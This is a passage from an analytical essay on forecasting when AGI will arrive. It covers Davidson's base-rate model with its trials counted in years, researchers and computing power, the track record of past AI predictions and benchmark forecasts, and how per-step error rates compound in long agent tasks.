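| Developments that transformed work and society | At most 1 in 130 | Some | At most 2.0% |
| High-impact technologies that research fields were pursuing in 2020 | At most 1 in 100, or 1 in 300 on a stricter assumption | Little | At most 2.3%, or 1.1% |
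| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least | 1.6% |

Nuclear power is one of the successes in the first class. Davidson points out that physicists didn't know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, yet there was an atomic bomb by 1945 and a nuclear power plant by 1951. He lists 11 such achievements, with a median completion time of 75 years. Taken at face value, that median would make *a* about 76 and the chance of AGI in 2027 to 2030 about 2.7%. But the list leaves out the fields that failed, and AGI may be harder than most of the achievements on it. He therefore also made a more cautious estimate, a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years, which gives his preferred value of 1 in 300.

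The second class is the most useful for a sceptic because it quantifies a common objection, that AGI would change the world too much to be realistic. Davidson counts two comparable transformations in about 10,000 years: the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Two in 10,000 years is one in 5,000 a year, or 0.12% over six years. That is very close to Bouchard's limit of 0.1%, and the next transformation might not be AGI.

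Davidson gets a much higher figure because he assumes that a transformation is more likely in a year when technology improves faster. Technology improved very slowly for most of those 10,000 years, so most of them count for little. On that assumption, two transformations imply an annual chance of between 1 in 130 and 1 in 40 for the late 1950s, which is 38 to 125 times the simple estimate. Some adjustment of this kind seems right, because it would be odd if a new technology were as likely in a Stone Age year as in 2027. But the size of the adjustment depends on two cases, which are hardly enough to test it.

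The third class is a check on the method. If every ambitious research field got a generous probability, the total would imply far more breakthroughs than happen. Davidson assumed that fields were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020 and that, on average, fewer than one would arrive every two decades. These assumptions gave him the limit of 1 in 100.

The fourth has the best data. The research group AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. Davidson doubted that proving a theorem was much like building AGI. The figure also comes from a period when people solved conjectures without AI, and a base rate is only useful while the conditions that produced it stay roughly the same. The rate is probably higher since the proofs of 2026.

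Davidson's reviewers suggested other reference classes. One was very hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, telling the future, making gold cheaply from lead and flying to the moon. These suggest a tiny annual chance of AGI, but people did reach the moon, within decades of starting serious work on rockets. Another was the time between the first conception of a technology and a working version. For computers, this took about a century, from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing. If the median were a century, *a* would be about 100 and the chance of AGI for 2027 to 2030 would be about 2.3%.

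AGI also belongs to the class of technologies that enthusiasts have predicted would arrive soon. Davidson proposed collecting predictions of transformative technologies made between about 1850 and 1920 and counting how many came true. Such a list could support a low probability. But by Laplace's rule, after *k* failed predictions and no successes, the next has a 1/(*k* + 2) chance of coming true, so it would take about a thousand failures in a row to support a probability as low as 0.1%.

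No reference class is clearly the right one. Davidson thought people could reasonably differ from his numbers by at least a factor of three in either direction, and he settled on a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 for the first-trial probability. That range gives a 0.4% to 2.3% chance of AGI arriving from 2027 to 2030.

### What 0.1% requires

Bouchard's forecast runs to late 2032, about six years after the end of 2026, so the formula gives 6/(*a* + 75). For that to be under 0.1%, *a* must exceed 5,925, which means a first-trial probability below about 1 in 5,900. Bouchard's other figure, under 0.02% by the end of 2034, requires a first-trial probability below about 1 in 40,000.

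If the first-trial probability is 1/*a*, there is a 50% chance of success within the first *a* − 1 years. Someone who gets 0.1% from this model must therefore think that a well-informed person in 1956 should have expected AGI to take about 5,900 years of continuous research, with less than a 2% chance of success in the first century. Davidson thought it would be hard to justify a first-trial probability below 1 in 3,000, and even 1 in 3,000 gives 0.2% by the end of 2032.

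The 70 years of failure add almost nothing to the case for a very low forecast. They lower the annual chance from 1 in 5,925 to 1 in 5,995 if *a* is 5,925, and from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370 if *a* is 300. Failure is informative only to someone who expected success, and anyone who thought AGI would take centuries has seen nothing surprising so far. So the fact that researchers have been trying since 1956 is a good answer to someone who is confident of AGI by 2030, but it can't lower a forecast from 1% to 0.1%.

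Davidson also varied how quickly failures lower the estimate. Assuming half an imaginary success instead of a whole one makes each failure count double, and he thought failures could not reasonably count for much more than that. With *a* at 300, this change lowers the estimate for 2027 to 2030 only from 1.1% to 0.9%.

Calendar base rates therefore support calling AGI by 2030 unlikely. They don't support saying that there is essentially no chance of it.

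### Counting researchers

A year in which thousands of people work on AI presumably offers a better chance of AGI than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson allows for this with an economic model of research by Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ *L* *A*^φ

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier and negative if they make them harder. Davidson takes φ to be less than 1, because the number of researchers grew exponentially through the twentieth century while technology improved at a roughly steady rate.

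Dividing both sides by *A*^φ and adding up over time shows that *A* is proportional to *R*^(1/(1 − φ)), where *R* is the total researcher-years worked so far. Each 1% increase in *R* therefore raises *A* by a fixed percentage, about 2% if φ is one half. If every 1% improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, then every 1% increase in total research also has a constant, unknown chance of producing it.

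Davidson therefore counts percentage growth. He rejected counting each researcher's year as a separate trial because, in an ever-growing field, that method would make success in the next year just as likely after a thousand years of failure as it was before.

American research as a whole grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, so he counts growth of that size as one ordinary year. In his preferred source, the number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year, so each calendar year counts as about 2.6 ordinary ones. The 70 years to 2026 count as about 179 failed trials, and the next four years as about ten new ones. With *a* at 300, the chance of AGI in 2027 to 2030 is 2.1%, nearly twice the calendar figure.

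The 11% growth rate is old, since it covers the two decades to 2019, and Davidson's other sources gave rates from 3% to 21%. If research grows by 21% a year from now to 2030, the estimate rises to 3.9%.

The chance of AGI could be higher if AI systems count as researchers. Each doubling of total research to date counts as about 16 trials, so three doublings by the end of 2030 would give about a 9% chance of AGI. For research to grow that fast, AI would have to do most of it. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether it will, so a base rate can't settle their disagreement.

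### Counting computing power

Davidson's other variant counts growth in the computing power used for the largest training run. To compare this with research, he used OpenAI's analysis of an image-recognition test. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 44, while total research roughly doubled. He concluded that 1% more research was worth about 5% more computing power, so he counts each 20% increase in computing power as one trial.

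Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 5 × 10¹⁷ times as much computing power as a dollar would have bought in 1956, which is equivalent to 223 successive increases of 20%. If each increase counts as one trial, and the largest training runs have grown fourfold a year since 2020, in line with Todd's estimate for leading models, there had been about 270 failed trials by the end of 2026. Four more years of such growth would add about 30 trials.

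| First-trial probability | Calendar years | Researchers | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| 1 in 300 | 1.1% | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3% | 3.5% | 7.6% |

Fast growth raises these estimates in two ways. First, it increases the number of trials, so the result depends less on how hard AGI seemed in 1956. Only this effect applies in the middle column, where growth is equally fast before and after 2026. The next four years still contain 4/74 of all the trials up to 2030, so the estimate can't exceed 5.4%.

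Second, when growth speeds up, a larger share of the trials falls in the future. Computing power has grown much faster recently than it did on average before 2020, so the next four years contain about a tenth of all the trials since 1956. That raises the limit to about 10%. It also makes very low forecasts harder to defend. A forecast under 0.1% by the end of 2032 would require a first-trial probability below about 1 in 15,000 if trials are measured by researchers, or 1 in 45,000 if they are measured by computing power.

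The same method implies that the chance would fall if investment slowed, as Todd expects. With growth of 50% a year instead of fourfold, each year would contain about two trials instead of nearly eight.

Davidson also tried comparisons with biology. He took 10²⁴ arithmetic operations as a rough estimate of what a human brain does in its first 30 years, and 10⁴¹ as an estimate for all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history. For each, he assumed a 50% chance of AGI by the time somebody used that much computation to develop a single system. With the same fourfold growth, the first comparison gives about a 6% chance of AGI for 2027 to 2030, and the second about 8.5%.

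The far more demanding requirement gives the higher chance because he combined the evolutionary estimate with a late start. He assumed that nobody could build AGI with less than about 10²¹ operations, enough to run a brain for two weeks while developers fixed its faults. AI developers passed that amount not long before GPT-3, so he didn't count the earlier decades of failure.

If the requirement is instead equally likely to fall at any power of ten between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹, with a 20% chance that it is higher, the estimate for 2027 to 2030 is about 13%. This is the highest figure any of his methods gives with these inputs, and the furthest from a pure base rate, because it relies on guesses about what AGI needs.

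### Davidson's forecast for 2036

Davidson combined these methods to forecast the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with a central estimate of 8% and a range from 1% to 18%.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, in calendar years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 100 |
| Starting weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight on researchers | 30% | 30% | 40% |
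| Starting weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The weights are intuitive guesses, and he adjusts them for the failures so far. Suppose someone in 1956 gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The first implied a 39% chance of AGI by 2020 and the second 6%. AGI didn't arrive, so the weights should move to 39% on the first and 61% on the second. The weight on AGI being impossible rises slightly for the same reason. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, a starting weight of 20% had risen to 23% by 2020.

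These figures need updating. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) puts the model's central estimate of the chance of AGI before 2030 at about 6%, but most of that period has passed without AGI. Davidson calculated that his 8% estimate for AGI by 2036 would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025.

Higher spending, by contrast, has pushed the forecast up. Davidson's central estimate assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2036, and his high estimate assumed $100 billion. Amodei projects that a model will cost $10 billion by about 2028, well above the central assumption. If Amodei is right, 4.6% is probably too low even by Davidson's method.

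### Could a sceptic get a lower number?

One way is to start counting earlier. People have always tried to save themselves work, so perhaps the search for AGI began in antiquity. A start in 5000 BC gives about 7,000 failures. With *a* at 300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 is then 0.08%, which is below Bouchard's limit. But this calculation again treats an ancient year as equal to a modern one. Davidson tried weighting years by world population, by economic growth and by technological progress, for which he used French income per person. The period from 5000 BC to 1956 then counted as 139 to 220 modern years, which puts the chance by the end of 2032 back at 1.0 to 1.2%.

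A better way is to divide AGI into several problems. Suppose researchers have worked on each since 1956, all are still unsolved, and we can't infer anything about the others from progress on one. Even with Laplace's very optimistic starting value, each has only a 7.8% chance of being solved by the end of 2032. The chance of solving two in time is 0.6%, and the chance of solving three is 0.05%. So with three problems, the probability falls below Bouchard's limit without assuming that any is especially hard.

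Bouchard's argument supplies candidates, such as learning from little data and learning from video, and learning on the job, the subject of Patel's complaint, could be a third. The calculation's weak point is its assumption that these problems are independent. Davidson calls that assumption aggressive, and notes that if AGI had consisted of 1,000 problems and researchers had solved 997, the calculation would leave out those 997 successes when estimating the odds for the last three. These three problems also look related, because a better learning algorithm might help with all of them. Someone who gives even a 10% chance that they are one problem gets about 0.8%, well above Bouchard's limit.

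The calculation also requires knowing that all three problems are unsolved, which the person in isolation couldn't know. If nobody knows how many problems remain, dividing AGI into parts doesn't lower the estimate. When Davidson kept the chance of success in the first century the same, dividing AGI into parts slightly raised his calendar figure for 2036, from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and 6.9% with a hundred. A project with many parts is very unlikely to succeed in its first few years, so more of the century's chance of success falls later.

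### Is a year of research really a trial?

An obvious objection is that the chance of success changes as researchers build on earlier work. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, however lucky they were. There is also no natural unit to count, and the estimated chance of AGI arriving from 2027 to 2030 ranges from about 1% to 5% depending on whether we count years, researchers or computing power.

Davidson agrees that the trials are unrealistic but argues that this matters less than it seems to. He also built a model in which researchers must complete a series of steps in order. It gave much lower chances in the early decades, but after about 50 years its annual chance was within a factor of two of the simple model's. He thinks the results depend mainly on how hard AGI seemed at the start, how much the failures count and how fast research is growing. He expects any other reasonable curve with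 the same inputs to change the answer by less than a factor of two, though he admits his argument for this isn't conclusive.

The reply works for the shape of the curve, but it doesn't help with choosing what to count. Davidson gives the three options similar weight, which seems reasonable for someone who knows nothing about how AI works. Larger training runs have produced better models since 2020, which is a reason to give computing power more weight, but that is inside-view evidence.

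Another worry is that the method could make anything look possible, including the arrival of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson answers that the inputs for those would be very different. No serious research field is working on either, people have hoped for them for much longer, and there is good reason to think they may be impossible. AGI has a large and growing field behind it, and human beings prove that general intelligence can exist.

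Definitions are a harder problem. Davidson admits that his judgements are too rough to reflect small changes in the definition of AGI. Bouchard's definition is stricter because it also requires human-level data efficiency, so its first-trial probability should be lower. But a drop from 1 in 300 to 1 in 5,900 is justified only if the extra requirements make AGI about 20 times harder in the model's terms, and we can't determine that from the reference classes.

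### A starting point for other evidence

The model's most serious limitation is that it ignores everything people have learned about AI itself. Davidson left this evidence out deliberately and meant his result as a starting point. In 2021 he thought it overstated the chance of AGI in the next few years, because AI systems were still far from being able to run a company, write a novel or do scientific research. To correct for this, he ruled out the years in which AGI seemed impossible and applied the model to the rest.

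He also describes cases where a model like this is useless. A base rate doesn't help predict the next iPhone if Apple has announced the release date. It doesn't help forecast a large civilisation on Mars either, because there would be obvious signs long before one existed. In 2026, AGI forecasters have less evidence than in these cases but more than the person in isolation. They have far more direct evidence than in 2021, so the base rate should count for less, but informed people still disagree about what the evidence means.

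Likelihood ratios measure how strong that evidence has to be. With *a* at 300, the estimate based on calendar years gives a 1.6% chance of AGI by the end of 2032. To lower that to 0.1%, a sceptic needs evidence with a ratio of about 1 to 16. The estimate based on computing power is 7.4%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes a ratio of 1 to 80. To reach a 50% chance by the end of 2030, someone needs a ratio of 92 to 1 if they start from the calendar estimate of 1.1%, or 19 to 1 if they start from the computing power estimate of 5.1%.

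A factor of 16 or 19 is large but not absurd, while a factor of 80 or 92 is much harder to justify when the experts who know the evidence best disagree about which conclusion it supports.

Nobody can yet check how well any of these methods work for AGI because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate them against. Davidson suggested testing his method on the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century.

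## How past forecasts have turned out

Nobody can score today's AGI forecasts until their dates arrive, but the dates of many older AI forecasts have passed. The famous ones, mostly from researchers and executives, have tended to be too optimistic, while survey forecasts of AI test scores and company revenue have mostly been too cautious, sometimes by years.

### Predictions that came too early

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. These forecasts of something close to AGI were badly wrong.

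Simon did somewhat better on narrower questions. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and a computer would prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after 39 years. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra, in 1996, after 38 years. If that result doesn't count as important, the theorem prediction took longer to come true.

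This history is a good reason to distrust forecasts that confidently name a date, but even a few dozen failed predictions would be far too few to justify a probability as low as 0.1%.

Expert surveys have produced more cautious forecasts. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a median estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047, so the date has hardly changed, and it is still too far off to test the forecasts.

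Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a well-known bad forecast in 2016. He said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. Bouchard and others retell this as a prediction that AI would eliminate all radiology jobs by 2021. Hinton was talking about performance, but his advice made sense only if the jobs were going to disappear. Both deadlines have passed, and radiologists are still in demand. A program can beat a radiologist at spotting one disease on one kind of scan and still leave most of the job undone.

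AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four of five settled predictions as misses, including Hinton's. The other misses are Amodei's prediction about code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one correct prediction was of a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But the site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be unusually bold, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often AI forecasts come true.

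### Amodei's 90%

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and nearly all of it in twelve. In September 2025, when the six months ended, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, estimated that AI was writing about 40% of all code, and 20 to 25% of the code that went into production. He thought Amodei's main mistake was overestimating how fast people would adopt the tools, although the models weren't ready either.

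One commenter replied that Amodei had never made clear whether he meant code at Anthropic or in the whole economy. That ambiguity matters more now that *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, October 2026) has reported that figure from a securities filing by the company.

Without qualification, "the code" most naturally means everybody's code. The filing has almost no bearing on that forecast, because an AI company is among the least typical employers of programmers. If Amodei meant only Anthropic's code, he was right about the direction but up to a year late, or a little more if his earlier limit counts, though the share may have passed 90% before September 2026. The fairest verdict is that the original forecast missed and a narrower version came true late.

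The filing also shows why a share of code is a poor measure of automation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of that, the remaining 10% would still be 4.5 times an engineer's total output in 2024. Engineers probably don't type that much, so either Claude's share was nearer 98% or the company counts code differently for the two figures. In either case, engineers still direct and review the work.

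A bigger forecast from Anthropic can soon be checked. In August 2025 Jack Clark, a company co-founder, said things were on track for somebody to be able to build "powerful AI" by the end of 2026 and run many copies of it in 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expected the forecast to be clearly proven wrong by mid-2027. He also pointed out that Anthropic had not made clear what probability it assigned to the forecast.

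Greenblatt expected that by early 2027, AI would succeed more than half the time at tasks that take a skilled engineer, new to the problem, a full working day. On METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed that level in February 2026, about a year ahead of his forecast.

### Benchmarks and revenue

Most recent forecasts from outside the AI companies have, like Greenblatt's, underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions, including those he made as a member of the LEAP panel. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, but only slightly. Progress they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

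| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
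| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were higher than most people's, but two of his five formal forecasts were still much too low. The other three were within his stated ranges or on course to be. His revenue forecast may still prove too optimistic, since his median for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

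He gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read low scores in the wrong way. When a score rises from 2% to 4%, it is tempting to expect another two points next time. If the score is really doubling, three more steps take it to 32% instead of 10%. (No score can double past 100%, so this works only near the bottom of the scale.)

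*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, reports the same kind of error. Specialists and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on three older tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Even among superforecasters, only the most optimistic quarter expected AI to score 60% or more on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030.

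In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast risks to humanity. By mid-2025 it could score 38 of their 172 questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall. The questions covered subjects such as bioweapons and renewable energy as well as AI, so the overall result doesn't show that the groups are equally good at forecasting AI.

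Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that LEAP made panelists choose among three preset scenarios for 2030. That format could well distort answers, but it can't explain the benchmark errors, because panelists supplied their own numbers for the benchmark questions.

### A famous problem in mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, by Todd's account, over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carried a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations came in September 2026, some 28 years earlier.

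In August and September 2025, LEAP asked a similar question of 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). They estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one, which is easier than solving one alone. The experts gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to Bazir's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. Todd himself gave only a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the result, and Marcus dismissed his July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy".

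A forecast of a 20% chance by 2030 and one with a median of 2054 gave similar odds for what actually happened, though the first sounds much closer to the truth. If the chance was the same every year, each implies a probability of only about 4% by September 2026. One event with a 4% chance wouldn't discredit the forecasters, but luck is a less plausible explanation when forecasts of benchmarks, time horizons and revenue were all too low as well.

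The 2024 survey's date also looks odd beside an earlier forecast. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to outperform people at every task, presumably including mathematics, by 2047. That is seven years before the 2024 respondents expected AI to solve one hard mathematical problem. The samples and questions differed, but the comparison suggests that many respondents don't think hard about how their dates fit together. Sarma and colleagues also warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about their field. If so, it is even more surprising that the forecast was too cautious by so much.

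### Forecasters who got the benchmarks right

Some forecasters did not underestimate the test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most followed the AI Digest, the site that ran the survey. Half expected AI to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040.

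The forecasters' median prediction for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were slightly too high on a software engineering test, predicting 88% against an actual 80.9%, and much too low on a cybersecurity test, predicting 62% against 82%. The FrontierMath result makes them look a little more accurate than they were, because some answered after OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this score was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement.

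Even this group badly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion; the true one was about $6.4 billion. But tripling the correct figure, the high end of the growth many of them expected, still gives only $19.2 billion.

Forecasters also overestimated how much the public would care. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

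### What cautious forecasters got right

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. Todd also expected this, writing that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". The result counts in favor of caution, but it is weak evidence about who is right on AGI, because people on both sides of that argument made the same forecast.

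Altman's claim about agents joining the workforce was overoptimistic in a similar way, and so was Amodei's if he meant everybody's code. Neither forecast could come true until people changed how they worked. Epoch AI quotes Patel as saying that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The survey mostly supports him. Revenue is the exception, because customers were paying for AI much sooner than almost anyone expected, even though the economy as a whole had hardly changed.

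### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

The AI Futures Project has kept an unusually full record of how its members have revised their forecasts. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists medians for Kokotajlo and Lifland up to January 2026. The April figures below apply the change of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues announced that month.

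| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | not recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

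The earliest figures are rough, because Lifland inferred some of Kokotajlo's medians from forecasts of other events.

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues had postponed their forecast of AGI in 2027. The reports were partly confused. A note added to their scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), explains that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were later. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029 has 2027 as the most likely year but a median in 2029. Comparing the old most likely year with the new median made the delay look longer than it was. Kokotajlo's forecast still moved later by more than two years, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

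In early 2025, an argument from Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between passing benchmarks and doing real work persuaded Kokotajlo to move his forecast later. AI also made no big jump that summer. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that it might manage eight-hour tasks by August 2025, but it fell far short. Lifland moved his own date later after correcting errors in the group's model and after a METR study in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

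In 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. By April, the time horizons METR measured were growing faster than the group had assumed. In August, Lifland and colleagues put Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder at November 2027, two years earlier than he had expected in January. METR's report on Anthropic then prompted the much larger change in November.

Lifland's forecast changed most strikingly. In August he gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, or very roughly 20% by the end of 2027. Three months later, he thought a superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to build, would probably arrive in 2027. A small part of the change since the spring may come from the group's decision in August that all its forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, it was unclear whether they did.

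A forecaster can reasonably move a date back and forth, but the direction of each revision should be hard to predict, because anyone who knows which way the next one will go ought to make it now. Kokotajlo moved his AGI date later four times in a row between February 2025 and January 2026, and then earlier three times in a row. That pattern suggests he adjusted too little each time, although seven revisions are too few to be sure. A sceptic can also point out that he forecast AGI to be four and a half years away in December 2022 and still almost five years away in January 2026.

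The group has also graded its scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, Lifland and colleagues had raised the estimate to 70 to 90%, though some of the rise may be due to their dropping several older predictions. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Its worst numerical error was on public concern, which rose much less than predicted. It also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened.

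The forecasters graded their own work. Even so, a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast has turned out to be only somewhat too fast, making it more accurate than most of the cautious forecasts.

### How far the record should move a forecast

Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and admitting he was too cautious strengthens that case. His review also covers only 18 months, when AI improved unusually quickly. Someone who reviewed the 1970s in the same way would find forecasts that were too optimistic.

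The misses in that period are also correlated. Suppose five forecasts were too low, and each miss was twice as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. If the misses were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 32, which would raise a 10% chance of AGI by 2030 to 78%. If one faster trend caused all five, the ratio would be only 2, and the chance would rise to 18%. The second calculation is much nearer the truth, because the same better models raised the test scores, the time horizons and the revenue.

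How much a wrong benchmark forecast matters also depends on how many years someone expects between mastering the benchmark and reaching AGI. Imagine two forecasters who both expected AI to master FrontierMath in 2030. One expected AGI two years after that, and the other expected it twenty years after. The scores arrived more than three years early. If neither forecaster changes their estimate of the remaining gap, the first one's AGI date moves from 2032 to about 2028 or 2029, while the second's moves from 2050 to about 2047. The second forecaster's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2030 therefore barely changes.

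Epoch AI mentions that the forecasters Lifland and Erdil have disagreed less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what the scores mean. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. The later group did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. However, about four in five of that group still expected human-level AI by 2040, so the survey is weak evidence of how well people who expect AGI in 2060 would have done.

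This evidence counts more against Bouchard's position than Erdil's, because Bouchard's included predictions about what models would fail to do. Even so, a ratio of 2 raises a probability of 0.1% only to 0.2%, and the full 32 would raise it to about 3%. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 will be a better test than any benchmark, because it is about AI taking over AI research, and it can be checked in thirteen months.

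## Why a good demonstration is not yet a reliable product

Patel remarked that models become impressive sooner than they become useful. This is because whoever gives a demonstration can pick the task and show the attempt that worked, while customers bring whatever tasks they have and need nearly every attempt to work.

Suppose a self-driving car makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles. About nine in ten 100-mile demonstrations will go perfectly, but an owner who drives 12,000 miles in a year can expect a dozen dangerous mistakes. So even an honest, flawless demonstration can provide almost no evidence that the car is safe to sell.

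### How errors compound

Much work is a chain of steps in which a single uncorrected mistake can ruin the result. If each step succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, a task with *n* steps succeeds with probability *s*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

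Someone who tried two agents on a few short tasks would struggle to tell one that gets 99% of steps right from one that gets 99.9% right. Over 100 steps, the first agent succeeds about 37% of the time and the second about 90%. So a model can look very capable and still fail at long jobs. But a steady fall in the error rate can also make a nearly useless agent useful quite suddenly.

An agent can get the same improvement by fixing its mistakes. If it makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an error behind, and its success rate on a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. Programmers work this way, using error messages to find and fix what failed. That is probably one reason agents became useful in software first.

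Repair works less well when the agent can't see the error. Suppose half of its mistakes come from a misunderstanding that it repeats when it checks its own work. If it still fixes nine in ten of the others, 0.55% of steps leave an error behind, and the agent completes the 100-step task only 58% of the time.

Errors also cluster, which the formula doesn't account for. An agent that errs on 1% of steps overall might make no mistakes on nine tasks in ten and err on 10% of the steps in the rest. It would complete about 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%, but fail the other 10% almost every time. METR's time horizons suggest a lot of clustering. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a constant error rate, its 50% horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80% horizon of nearly four hours. METR measured 1 hour 10 minutes, so some fairly short tasks must have been hard for the model for reasons other than length.

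### Consistency on easy questions

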